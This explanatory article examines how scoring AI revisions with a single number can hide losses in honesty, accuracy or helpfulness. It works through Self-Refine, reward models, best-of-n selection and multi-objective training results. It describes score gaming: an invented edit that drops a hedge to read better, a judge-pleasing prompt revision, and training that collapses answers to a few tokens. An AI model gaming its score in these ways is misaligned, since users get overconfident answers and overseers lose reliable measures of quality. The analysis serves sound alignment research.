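# How revising AI answers can improve one value and degrade another

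## Revision, values and the single score

A revision is a version of a text that a person or a model has changed to improve it. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often revise an answer before the user sees it, and developers often have a model revise text before they train another model on it. Automated systems usually decide whether to keep a revision using a single score, a number (or scalar) that stands for overall quality. However, a revision can raise the score while making an answer better written but less honest, or safer but less helpful.

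### Where revision happens

In self-refinement, a model gives feedback on its own answer and rewrites it, usually several times, before it replies. Developers use a related procedure, critique and revision, to make training data. A model criticises an answer against a stated principle and then rewrites it. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used this procedure to turn harmful answers into harmless ones and trained a model on the results. Other developers have a model rewrite existing text, such as old answers or web pages, before training begins. Users don't read these revisions, but the next model learns from whatever the rewriting changed.

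Most people know AI revision from writing assistants. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, sorted a representative sample of conversations by topic and found that writing is the most common work-related use. Writing makes up about 40% of work messages, and two thirds of all writing requests are for changes to text that the user supplied, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. Counts, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI in the Enterprise*, found that editing text also accounts for almost a quarter of all use of Microsoft's M365 Copilot Chat in offices. Their wider category of content refinement rose from under 22% of prompts to 28.5% between June and September 2025. Those figures leave out the edits that people make with Copilot inside a document or an email, so they probably understate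 how often people edit with Copilot.

These users' requests are often vague. The students in *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) pasted in a sentence and asked for a better one, sometimes through a long series of requests about the same passage. "Better" doesn't specify which quality to improve, so the revision depends on a guess. Some assistants at least let users inspect the resulting changes. *PeerPen* (2026) describes a tool for people who write replies in online mental health support groups. It breaks a proposed revision into separate suggestions, each of which replaces or inserts a piece of text, and the writer can continue editing. Seeing the changes separately gives the writer a chance to catch a bad one, while an automated loop has to rely on the score for this.

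### One turn of the loop

*SELF-REFINE* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) presents an early and very simple form of self-refinement. One model does every job, with a different prompt for each, and needs no further training. A full turn, including scoring, goes as follows.

1. The model writes a draft, y₀, in reply to the user's input x.
2. The same model reads x and the draft and writes feedback, f₀. The prompt asks for feedback that points to particular phrases and proposes a concrete change.
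3. The model reads the input, the draft and the feedback, and writes a new version, y₁. In later rounds it also sees the whole history, so that yₜ₊₁ depends on x, y₀, f₀ and everything up to yₜ and fₜ.
4. The model scores the new version.
5. The program keeps that version or discards it, and either stops or returns to step 2. Self-Refine ran for at most four rounds.

The last two steps varied from task to task. By default, Self-Refine returned the last version. For dialogue (continuing a conversation), the model's feedback step scored each reply from its total on ten aspects, with up to three points for each (relevant, informative, interesting, consistent, helpful, engaging, specific, safe, fluent, and showing an understanding of the user), for a maximum of 30. Neither honesty nor factual accuracy was among them. In one worked example, a reply about table tennis got full marks for safety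 and fluency, one point for being informative, and 20 overall. The program then chose the revision with the highest total. It did not consider the first draft, so a draft that was better than all its revisions could not be chosen.

The researchers tried the method on seven tasks with three models of the time, GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4, and reported an average gain of about 20 percentage points over answers written in one go. That average combines different kinds of measures. For dialogue, acronyms and rewriting reviews with the opposite sentiment, GPT-4 and human judges chose which of two outputs they preferred. The human judges were the researchers themselves, who did not know which output was which. Other tasks had their own measures, such as the share of required keywords that a sentence contained. The largest gain was in dialogue, where GPT-4's preference score rose from 25.4 to 74.6.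 The smallest was in mathematics, the only task that counted correct answers, where GPT-4 rose from 92.9 to 93.1 and GPT-3.5 did not change. This was largely because the models could not find their own mistakes; in 94% of cases, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good.

The 20-point gain is evidence that judges preferred the revised outputs, or that the outputs did better on the task's own measure. Nobody scored honesty, so the gain is no evidence about it. Madaan and colleagues also noticed that quality could fall between rounds. In one acronym example, the total score went from 11 to 17, down to 12 and up to 17 again, as the name became easier and then harder to pronounce and spell. They dealt with this by keeping the version with the highest total. In their error analysis of the dialogue task, they reported that rewrites introduced a new problem 20% of the time. Later tests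 of self-refinement on models' factual answers also found losses of accuracy.

### From preferences to one number

In Self-Refine, the model that wrote the answer also scores it. When developers train a model or pick the best of many candidate answers, they more often score answers with a separate reward model trained on preferences or ratings.

Training starts from comparisons. A judge, who may be a person or another model, sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The reward model gives each answer a number, r, and a standard formula from statistics, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the gap between two numbers into a prediction about the judge's choice:

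P(judge prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A and B have the same score, the formula predicts an even split. If A leads by 1, the judge should pick it about 73% of the time, and if it leads by 2, about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. After that, the model can score a single answer without comparing it to another. Because the zero point is arbitrary, only differences between scores are meaningful.

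A judge may weigh several qualities before choosing an answer, but the recorded choice doesn't separate them. Madaan and colleagues asked GPT-4 to compare acronyms on ease of pronunciation, ease of spelling, relation to the title and positive connotation, and to give one overall verdict. Qualities can also be merged later, during training. Bai and colleagues combined human comparisons about helpfulness with AI comparisons about harmlessness, and trained one preference model (another name for a reward model) on the mixture. Its score for an answer doesn't show how much each quality contributed.

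### What the number stands for

An attribute is a quality of a text that a judge can score separately. AI companies already treat attributes as distinct when they write down what they want from a model. For example, *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) lists honesty, factuality, personality and style as separate items among OpenAI's default behaviours for its models.

Helpfulness is how well an answer gives people what they need to understand something or act on it. Safety is how well it avoids harm, which Bai and colleagues take to include both damage to the user and assistance with a user's harmful aims. Style covers wording, clarity, order, length and tone. Factual accuracy is how well an answer's claims match the world. Honesty is how well those claims match what the answer's author believes, including how sure the author is.

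Accuracy and honesty are easy to confuse because a truthful, well-informed speaker has both. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) built a test that measures them separately. They ask a model several times, in neutral terms, about a checkable fact such as the US poverty rate in 2020, and treat a consistent answer as the model's belief. Then they pressure the model to state something else, for instance in a text meant to persuade an audience, and record its statement. They measure accuracy by comparing the belief with the truth, and honesty by comparing the statement with the belief. A model can therefore be accurate but dishonest if it knows the right figure and writes another, or honest but inaccurate if it repeats a wrong figure that it believes.

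Accuracy and honesty also diverged in the results. Across 27 models, the computing power used in training had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. The models dated from early 2025 or before and were tested in situations designed to elicit dishonesty, so the scores don't indicate how honest models are in everyday use. But they do show that a rise in one is poor evidence of a rise in the other.

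Whether a model has beliefs in any fuller sense is a separate dispute, and it limits what anyone can measure. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) also distinguishes dishonesty from incompetence, and adds that honesty has no working definition when researchers cannot tell what a model assesses as true. An honest system can still make false statements. *Truthful AI* (2021) raises the possibility of a system that changes its own beliefs to match any falsehood it is about to state, and so remains honest.

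In revision, the most important part of honesty is expressing the right level of confidence. In its 2026 constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave, Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated, meaning that it should not convey a belief with more or less confidence than it has. By that standard, the word "may" is part of what a sentence claims. OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec (2025), ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. Deleting a hedge therefore moves a right answer from second place to first and a wrong answer from fourth to last, and an editor who hasn't checked the fact cannot know which has happened.

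### An invented example

The following case is made up, and so are its scores, which run from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). A user has felt dizzy since starting new blood pressure tablets and asks whether the tablets are to blame. A model drafts a cautious and rather clumsy answer:

> The tablets may be causing the dizziness, which some people get in the first weeks of taking them, but there are other possible causes. Getting up slowly can help. You shouldn't stop the tablets on your own. If the dizziness continues or you faint, you should call your doctor.

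Edit A is the result of a request to polish the draft:

> Your tablets are causing the dizziness. This is common in the first weeks and easy to manage: stand up slowly, keep taking the tablets, and call your doctor if you faint or the dizziness persists.

Edit B tidies the draft and leaves its claims alone:

> The tablets may be causing your dizziness. Some people get it in the first weeks, though there are other causes. Stand up slowly, and do not stop the tablets on your own. Call your doctor if the dizziness goes on, and straight away if you faint.

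Edit C replaces most of the advice with a referral:

> Dizziness can have many causes. Please see a doctor, who can look into your symptoms and your medication.

| Version | Honesty | Helpfulness | Safety | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Edit A (polished, drops "may") | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Edit B (careful tidying) | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Edit C (mostly "see a doctor") | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.95 | 0.60 |

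Edit A reads best by far, and its directness makes it a little more useful. It loses 0.20 on honesty because it sounds more certain about the cause than the draft did, with no new evidence. Even if the tablets are to blame, edit A overstates what the evidence supported, and if the cause is an ear infection, it is wrong where the draft was not. OpenAI's Model Spec has a very similar example, in which a user gets dizzy on standing up. An answer that sets out possible causes and says when to see a doctor complies with the rules, while the flat diagnosis "You have orthostatic hypotension" (a drop in blood pressure on standing) violates them. Nobody asked for edit A to change the answer's certainty, so the honesty loss is an off-target change, meaning a change in an attribute that the request left alone. Under the Model Spec, a model transforming a text should also leave alone whatever the user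 did not ask it to change.

Edit C scores 0.95 for safety because almost nothing in it could hurt anyone. Bai and colleagues point out that an assistant that answered every question with "I don't know" would be harmless but also useless, and Anthropic warns Claude against treating an unhelpful answer as automatically safe. One could also dispute the 0.95, since a user who cannot get an appointment for two weeks, and who no longer sees the warning against stopping the tablets, may be worse off than with the draft. The score makes sense if the grader looks only for dangerous content in the text.

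Edit B is the least striking of the three. It raises helpfulness and safety by 0.05 each and style by 0.10, without lowering any other score.

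## Why a rising total can conceal a falling part

Edit B is a Pareto improvement, meaning that it improves at least one attribute and worsens none. But a program that ranked the three edits by their average score would keep edit A, which lowers honesty by 0.20. This can happen even if every individual score is right, because adding the scores lets gains in other attributes outweigh the loss in honesty.

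### The arithmetic of one edit

An edit's change vector lists the revised version's score minus the draft's for each attribute. The draft of the dizziness answer averages 0.65, and the edits compare with it as follows.

| Edit | Honesty | Helpfulness | Safety | Style | Change in average | New average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.20 | +0.10 | 0 | +0.40 | +0.075 | 0.725 |
| B | 0 | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.10 | +0.050 | 0.700 |
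| C | 0 | −0.25 | +0.25 | +0.10 | +0.025 | 0.675 |

A weighted total S moves by the weighted sum of the entries:

ΔS = w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + … + w_kΔ_k

With four equal weights, edit A raises the average by ¼ × (−0.20 + 0.10 + 0 + 0.40) = 0.075. The gain in style outweighs the fall in honesty because it is twice as large. Edit C also raises the average, although it lowers helpfulness by 0.25, so a program that accepted any increase in the average would accept all three edits.

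The weights determine how much gain on one attribute offsets a loss on another. Suppose honesty has weight w and the other three attributes share the rest equally. Edit B overtakes edit A once w passes one third, but edit A still beats the draft until w reaches about 0.45. If edit A were the only candidate, a program that put 40% of its weight on honesty would keep it. Raising w increases the gain needed elsewhere to offset a loss of honesty, but a large enough gain can still offset it. Multiplying the scores, setting floors or normalising each attribute separately would change these trade-offs. Equal weights also don't guarantee equal influence. Edit A leads edit B by 0.30 on style, the widest gap between them on any attribute, and that gap decides the ranking.

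A single number can still preserve exactly the ordering that a task needs, as Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*. Someone who would knowingly give up 0.20 of honesty for 0.40 of style should choose edit A. But few people would want that trade in medical advice, and the figure 0.725 does not show that it took place.

### How often everything improves

Suppose that edits change four attributes at random. Each attribute is as likely to rise as to fall, by the same amounts, and the four changes are independent. The chance that all four rise is (½)⁴, or 1 in 16. The total rises half the time, because a sum of independent symmetric changes is itself symmetric. Whenever all four attributes rise, the total must rise as well. Among the edits that raise the total, the share that improves everything is therefore

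(1/16) ÷ (1/2) = 1/8

For k attributes, the share is 2^−(k−1) for any positive weights. Self-Refine's dialogue score has ten attributes, so the share is 1 in 512.

Random editing is a pessimistic assumption, because a competent reviser improves attributes more often than it harms them, and many edits leave an attribute unchanged, as edit B does with honesty. Even so, if each attribute rose in 80% of edits, independently of the others, all four would rise in only 41% of edits.

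Correlation can matter more than the number of attributes. When changes to four attributes are uncorrelated and normally distributed with equal spread, 1 in 8 edits that raise the total is a Pareto improvement. If every pair of attributes instead has a correlation of 0.5, the share rises to 2 in 5, and with perfect correlation it is 100%. With negative correlation it falls below 1 in 8, and it approaches zero as the common correlation nears −1/3, the lowest value that all pairs among four attributes can share.

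*Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) argues that better answers tend to be better in several ways at once, such as helpfulness, correctness and coherence, so that the attributes' covariances with overall preference typically add up to a positive number. But the sum can be positive even if one covariance is negative, and honesty's could be negative.

### Choosing the best of many edits

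A system can also generate several revisions and keep the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-n selection. This involves no training, but Wahi notes that it can still exploit a scorer's mistakes, because with more revisions, it is more likely that the scorer overrates at least one.

The size of the effect on one attribute is easy to calculate if the changes are jointly normal. Let the change in attribute i have mean zero, standard deviation σᵢ, and correlation ρᵢ with the total.

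1. The highest of n totals lies, on average, M_n standard deviations above the mean, where M_n is the expected maximum of n standard normal variables.
2. For each standard deviation that the total rises, attribute i moves by ρᵢσᵢ on average.
3. The expected change in attribute i in the chosen edit is therefore ρᵢ × σᵢ × M_n.

For 16 candidates, M_n is about 1.77. If honesty has a correlation of −0.3 with the total and a standard deviation of 0.1, the chosen edit loses 0.3 × 0.1 × 1.77, or about 0.053, of honesty on average. An edit picked at random would lose nothing on average. The loss grows slowly with the number of candidates, from 0.031 with four to 0.075 with a hundred. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives an upper bound on M_n of the square root of 2 log n, which grows very slowly.

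A correlation of −0.3 is a strong assumption, because honesty is part of the total, which pushes the correlation up. With four independent attributes, equal weights and equal spreads, each attribute correlates at +0.5 with the total, and the best of 16 edits raises honesty by 0.088 on average. The correlation is negative only if honesty falls when other attributes rise, often enough to outweigh its own contribution to the total. That could happen if removing hedges reliably makes answers read better and seem more useful.

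The normal distribution is also an assumption. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) compared the reference scores of 8,192 answers to each of four prompts with a normal distribution, and found systematic departures, particularly in the tails. This matters because selection draws on the upper tail. With 64 candidates, about half of the chosen answers come from the top 1% of scores, as Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, calculate. They use a formula that works without normality:

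V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du

Here Q(u) is the average true quality of answers at position u in the score ranking, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, and V(n) is the expected quality of the chosen answer. If we measure honesty instead of quality, the honesty of the chosen edit depends, for large n, almost entirely on how honest the very highest-scoring edits are. Honesty could rise with the score through most of the range and fall sharply at the top, and the overall correlation between score and honesty might not reveal the drop.

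Gui and colleagues rarely saw such a collapse. In public data covering five tasks and 65 task–reward model pairings, the few failures were all in code generation. In a separate test on mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at the best of 4 answers and was about 6 percentage points lower at the best of 256, but only when the reward model, Tulu, was given the answers without the questions. When it was given both, there was no statistically supported decline. These results are reassuring about correctness on tasks with checkable answers, but the tests did not score honesty or tone, so they don't show how selection affects either.

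### The same covariance in training

The selection formula can also be written with covariance, because correlation times the attribute's standard deviation equals the covariance divided by the total's standard deviation. The covariance is positive when edits with an above-average total tend to be above average on the attribute, and negative when they tend to be below average on it. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, show that the same covariance determines how an attribute changes when developers train a model on a single score.

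They consider reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. One idealised training step multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(ηs), where s is its single score and η is the step size, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. For a small step, the average reward r_m for attribute m changes by approximately

Δr_m ≈ η × Cov(r_m, s)

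The covariance is over the answers that the model currently writes to a prompt, averaged over prompts. If s is a weighted sum with weights λ, it breaks down further:

Cov(r_m, s) = λ₁Cov(r_m, r₁) + λ₂Cov(r_m, r₂) + …

One term in this sum is the attribute's own variance, which is never negative, but the other terms can be. Extra weight on an attribute that is easy to improve can therefore make the sum negative for a harder one. The sign can also change during training, because the model's answers change.

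Lu and Jiang's simplest example has two possible answers. One is better for the attribute, and the other has the higher single score. Edits B and A fit this description, with honesty as the attribute. If the model writes edit A with probability p, the covariance of honesty with the total is

p(1 − p) × (0.80 − 0.60) × (0.70 − 0.725)

which is negative whenever both answers are possible. Say that p starts at 0.5 and η is 10. The first step lowers expected honesty from 0.700 to 0.688, very close to the fall of 0.0125 that the law predicts. After ten steps the model writes edit A 92% of the time. Expected honesty is then 0.615, while the expected total has risen from 0.713 to 0.723. Further training moves the model towards always writing edit A.

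The experiments applied Lu and Jiang's method of combining several objectives, and nine established ones, to small open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Answers to mathematics problems received three rewards, each 0 or 1. Accuracy required the right final answer, clarity required a marked final answer and visible steps, and conciseness required an answer shorter than the running average in training. Simple rules computed all three, so errors by an AI judge cannot explain the results.

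On an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy started at 0.48, rose to between 0.53 and 0.58, and then fell to between 0.38 and 0.46 under nine of the ten methods. Over the same period, answers shrank from 530 tokens (word fragments) to between 90 and 340, and clarity generally improved. The untuned version began with almost no correct answers, so it still gained accuracy overall. With equal weights, however, its accuracy rose to about 0.50 and then fell to 0.36, as clarity rose to 0.99 and answers shrank from 989 tokens to 113.

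Reinforcement learning can be unstable even with one objective, so Lu and Jiang also trained the untuned model on accuracy alone. Its accuracy ended at 0.535, down 0.059 from its peak, compared with a drop of 0.141 when it trained on all three rewards. Most of the loss therefore came from combining the objectives. Training on conciseness alone produced two-token answers, none of which were correct.

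The same conflict appeared in other tasks. When the instruction-tuned model was trained to write programs, the share of programs that passed their tests fell from 0.565 to 0.424 as the programs shrank from 73 tokens to 19. In summarisation, the summaries had shrunk to about four tokens by the end of training. Their coverage of the reference summary fell from 0.241 to 0.054, while their faithfulness, measured by word overlap with that summary, rose.

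Other models behaved differently. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, eight of the ten methods improved all three mathematics rewards. Of the remaining two, the equal-weight sum improved the other two rewards but lost accuracy, and one method failed to learn. Qwen3-8B-Base's accuracy rose from 0.31 to 0.80 while its answers shortened from about 1,900 tokens to 650. Size does not explain the difference, since accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.38 on Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.74 to 0.51 on Ministral 8B.

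The covariance law does not fully explain the fall in accuracy either. On the untuned Qwen2.5 model, accuracy fell from its peak even though its covariance with the total was positive for nearly every prompt. The law describes one small step and may not predict the result of many. Lu and Jiang offer a second theory, in which training stalls near solutions that favour the easy objectives, but some of its terms require too much computation for modern models. The law explained the results better on an instruction-following test, where helpfulness, measured as a word count capped at 150, had a negative covariance with the total on 42% of prompts. Helpfulness fell by 0.04, while constraint-following improved by 0.19.

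#### COVER

Lu and Jiang's remedy, COVER, uses the law to adjust each attribute's weight during training. It keeps a running average of each attribute's covariance with the signal that drives the update. If the average is below a target, COVER raises that attribute's weight in proportion to the shortfall. It never lowers a weight, and if every attribute meets its target, it behaves like an ordinary weighted sum.

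On the untuned Qwen2.5 model, COVER with its highest target reduced the fall in accuracy from 0.149 to 0.101 and raised final accuracy from 0.358 to 0.435. By the end, accuracy had 74% of the total weight, and the conciseness score was 0.859 instead of 0.959. With targets inside the covariance's usual range, COVER did no better than equal weights. In programming, it reduced the loss from 0.141 to 0.090 but again lowered conciseness. It could not prevent the collapse in summarisation, because coverage fell faster than its weight could rise. On a 7-billion-parameter model, only a low target worked reliably, and the highest target increased the average fall in accuracy. COVER therefore slows a gradual loss by shifting some of it to another attribute, which Lu and Jiang note is not a Pareto improvement.

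### Attributes missing from the score

Changing the weights can only help an attribute that is in the total. Honesty often isn't, as with Self-Refine's dialogue score.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analyse this case in general terms. A designer cares about a number of attributes, but the score covers only some of them. The attributes compete for limited resources, and each has a minimum value. They prove that if a system optimises such a score until it settles, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the system could raise the score by lowering that attribute slightly and shifting the freed resources to a scored one, so it would not have settled.

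Their example is a recommender system whose four attributes are advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. True value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The score includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose each attribute has a minimum of zero and the system starts with 1 each of revenue and engagement and 7 each of diversity and well-being. True value starts at 16. If resources shift evenly, it rises to 20 when all four attributes reach 5. But the score keeps rising until revenue and engagement are both 7.07 and the other two are zero. True value is then 14.1, lower than at the start, even though the score has risen throughout.

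An omitted attribute can fall to its minimum without disaster if that minimum is tolerable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore also ask when true value must fall without limit. This happens if the minimum is low enough and going too far in any direction leads to an impossible or undesirable state. Diminishing returns, with some technical conditions, guarantee the second requirement.

The argument applies only partly to revising text. In a hundred-word reply, a caveat does leave less room for advice. But first drafts are rarely so good that improving one attribute must worsen another, as edit B shows, and a few rounds of revision are far from unlimited optimisation. The theorem applies better to long training on a fixed score than to a single edit.

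Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied a similar problem in pay in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. They discuss a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication to concentrate on the basic skills tested. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker divides attention between tasks, and payment for one task draws attention away from the others. They apply it to a builder who renovates a house. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worth nothing without these. Any bonus for punctuality leads the builder to put all effort into punctuality, so the best contract is a fixed wage with no bonus.

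This result depends on the builder being willing to do some work without a bonus and to divide it as the owner asks. Whether a language model has anything comparable depends on its earlier training. The result also depends on the tasks competing. If teaching basic skills made it easier to teach higher-order thinking, Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would support stronger rewards for test scores. For a revision, it similarly matters whether improvements in style tend to improve accuracy or replace it.

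Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the economic model to AI systems trained on reward models. They assume that a system's behaviour depends partly on the score and partly on the designer's real goals, and that the system has a fixed amount of effort to divide among attributes. Suppose two attributes matter equally but only one is in the score, and the score and the real goals have equal influence. If quality grows with the square root of effort, the scored attribute gets 80% of the effort and the omitted one gets 20%, although an even split would be best. Quality on the omitted attribute falls, but not to its minimum, because the real goals still influence the system's behaviour.

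Wang and Huang call this distortion inevitable, which is true under their assumptions, because separate attributes compete for a fixed budget of effort. In practice, an omitted attribute may stay where it was. Wahi describes a system in use where an automated prompt revision adopted an AI judge's preferred vocabulary. The share of explanations that the judge passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system became no more precise at identifying defects, which was its job.

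Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The first is to hold the omitted attributes constant, so that any gain in a suitable score is a real gain. For text, this is preservation, the degree to which a revision keeps what it was not meant to change. Preservation is hard to enforce for attributes that nobody has listed. The second remedy is to let people update the score regularly, as different attributes come to matter most.

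### Averages over many edits

Developers also average results over many edits, and this can hide losses even when they report each attribute separately. For answers that are simply right or wrong, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Refining Over Resampling*, define two rates. The recovery rate is the share of all questions on which a revision turns a wrong answer into a right one. The regression rate is the share on which it turns a right answer into a wrong one. The change in accuracy is the difference:

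change in accuracy = recovery rate − regression rate

Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, and revision fixes 60 wrong answers but spoils 60 right ones. Accuracy stays at 70%, so a report of "no change" would be correct, but it would leave out that revision spoiled nearly 9% of the answers that were originally right.

When drafts are better, a reviser can spoil only a smaller share of the right answers before accuracy falls. A reviser that fixes a fifth of all wrong answers breaks even on these questions if it spoils 8.6% of the right ones. If the drafts were 95% correct, it would break even at about 1%, because there would be far fewer errors to fix and more right answers to spoil.

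Bilal and colleagues found that models sometimes improved and sometimes worsened their own mathematics when they revised it. In their method, a model writes eight solutions to a problem and puts each through four rounds of criticism and correction, and a majority vote decides the answer. With a small Qwen2.5 model, this raised accuracy on one set of problems from 29.4%, for a vote without revision, to 58.0%, but it used much more computation. Individual corrections were far less reliable than the vote, and for some models and rounds they did more harm than good. On one geometry problem, a solution had the right answer, 28°, after the second and third rounds, but the critique in the fourth round missed a new error and the solution ended at 112°. The vote was still right because five of the other seven solutions ended at 28°, but a user who received only the 112° solution would have had the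 wrong answer.

Averages of graded scores can also hide declines. In the earlier case of four independent attributes, choosing the best of 16 edits raised honesty by 0.088 on average, but about one in six of the chosen edits would still lower it.

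## What reward models reward in a revision

Whether an attribute rises or falls under a single score depends on its covariance with that score, which depends on what the score rewards. A reward model gives a number without reasons, so researchers infer what it rewards from the ratings it was trained on and from how its scores change when they edit a text.

### Data rated one attribute at a time

Most preference data records only which answer a judge chose. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) warn in *HelpSteer* that a model trained on such data can learn incidental patterns, such as favouring longer answers even when they are unhelpful. The researchers had people rate several attributes as well as overall helpfulness.

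*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), a larger successor, collected ratings of 21,362 answers. At least three people rated each answer from 0 to 4 on five attributes. The agreement figures below run from 0 (no better than chance) to 1.

| Attribute | Agreement between raters | Correlation with helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.79 | 1 |
| Correctness | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.43 | 0.50 |
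| Complexity | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.55 | 0.06 |

The agreement is partly due to selection, because the researchers and their contractor discarded about half of all annotations. In the first round of collection, agreement on helpfulness was only 0.47.

Squaring the correlations gives the share of variation in each attribute that the helpfulness rating accounts for: 89% for correctness, 25% for coherence and less than 1% for verbosity. The figure for correctness may be high because raters found wrong answers unhelpful, or because they assumed that answers which seemed helpful were also correct.

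These correlations depend on which answers were rated. Coherence had a correlation of 0.63 with helpfulness in the first HelpSteer data, but a lower one in the later data. Wang and colleagues attribute the fall to better models: almost every answer was now coherent, so coherence rarely separated more helpful answers from less helpful ones. Raters would presumably still object to an incoherent answer. A revision can therefore damage a quality that seemed unimportant in the data only because nearly every answer had it.

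HelpSteer2 has no rating for honesty, but Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) included one in *UltraFeedback*. They had GPT-4 rate about 256,000 answers from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. They defined honesty as knowing what one does and doesn't know and expressing uncertainty accordingly. To train a reward model, they averaged the four ratings, so high ratings on the other three could offset a low one for honesty.

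Rating aspects separately may still help, even if the ratings are then averaged. Cui and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-4's ratings of the four aspects in UltraFeedback and another on its single overall ratings. On WebGPT, a set of human comparisons that neither model had trained on, the aspect-based model predicted 65.2% of choices and the other 62.0%. On three other datasets, they were within about a percentage point of each other. GPT-4 had also seen four answers side by side when it rated aspects, but only one at a time when it gave overall ratings, so seeing the answers together could explain the advantage.

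A low mark for correctness doesn't show where in a long answer the mistake is, so in *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had people write feedback of 50 to 250 words and other people edit the answers to follow it. Many early editors followed their own opinions instead. Their edits shortened answers by 122 characters on average, while edits that followed the feedback added 33. Wang and colleagues suspect that editors cut text because deleting is easier than writing.

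They paired the two kinds of edit to train a model to recognise a good one. They also added pairs in which the worse version was an exact copy of the original, because a model trained on the human edits often changed nothing. Human editors leave most of a text alone, so an unchanged copy already contains most of the words in a good edit. Together, the pairs teach a model to give lower scores to edits that make unrequested changes or leave out requested ones. However, nobody rated whether the edits kept the original's level of confidence.

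### ArmoRM: separate scores with changing weights

In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) built ArmoRM, a reward model that keeps ratings of different qualities separate until the last step. They objected to the usual practice of converting ratings into pairwise comparisons, which treats a 1 against a 5 the same as a 2 against a 3. ArmoRM scores an answer as follows.

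1. A language model with 8 billion parameters reads the prompt and the answer, and predicts 19 separate ratings, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity.
2. The program subtracts a multiple of the verbosity rating from each of the others: r′ᵢ = rᵢ − λᵢ × r_verbosity. Wang and colleagues choose each λᵢ so that the corrected rating has no correlation with verbosity across the UltraFeedback data.
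3. A small gating network reads the prompt and produces a weight gᵢ for each rating. The weights are never negative and add up to 1.
4. The final score is the weighted sum g₁r′₁ + g₂r′₂ + … + g₁₉r′₁₉.

The gating network learns its weights from pairwise preferences. It is meant to put more weight on safety when a prompt could easily lead to a dangerous answer, and more on helpfulness when a user asks for help with math. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model gives the better of two answers a higher score, ArmoRM scored 89.0, compared with 83.6 for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model of the same size.

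The gate depends only on the prompt, so every revision of the same answer gets the same weights. ArmoRM then scores each revision as a weighted sum, in which a gain in one attribute can offset a loss in another, though a developer can see which attributes have fallen from their separate ratings. The length correction removes a correlation with length across a whole dataset, so a longer revision of a particular answer may still score higher because of its length.

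The architecture may also affect how a preference forms inside the model. *reward-lens* (2026) compares ArmoRM with Skywork, a reward model with a single output. On pairs chosen to test verbosity, Skywork's preference settled 93% of the way through its layers on average. ArmoRM's settled at 68% on average and varied far more between pairs. This is consistent with ArmoRM's gate responding to the prompt, but the two models also had different training data.

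### Spread as a sign of merged criteria

Most preference datasets have no separate ratings. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies what a reward model learns from such data. In the paper, "hidden context" means anything that influenced a judge's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the judge's identity or the criterion the judge used.

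Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard training on comparisons pooled from judges with different preferences ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average probability that an answer beats another one. A Borda count depends on how often judges prefer an answer, but not on how strongly they prefer it. Suppose that 80 of 100 judges prefer the polished edit A to the careful edit B by 1 unit of value, and that the other 20, who have been harmed by overconfident advice, prefer edit B by 10 units. Edit B is better by an average of 1.2 units. But edit A wins 80% of the comparisons, so a Bradley–Terry model trained on them would give edit A a reward 1.39 higher than edit B's. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the average value from choices alone.

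Their remedy is to detect the problem. Distributional preference learning predicts a range of possible values for each answer instead of one number. In one version the model outputs a mean and a variance, and training fits both to the recorded choices. If judges used conflicting criteria, the model can fit their choices better by giving the disputed answers a wide spread. A summary figure, r², measures how much of the variation in value the text itself explains:

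r² = variance of the means ÷ (variance of the means + average predicted variance)

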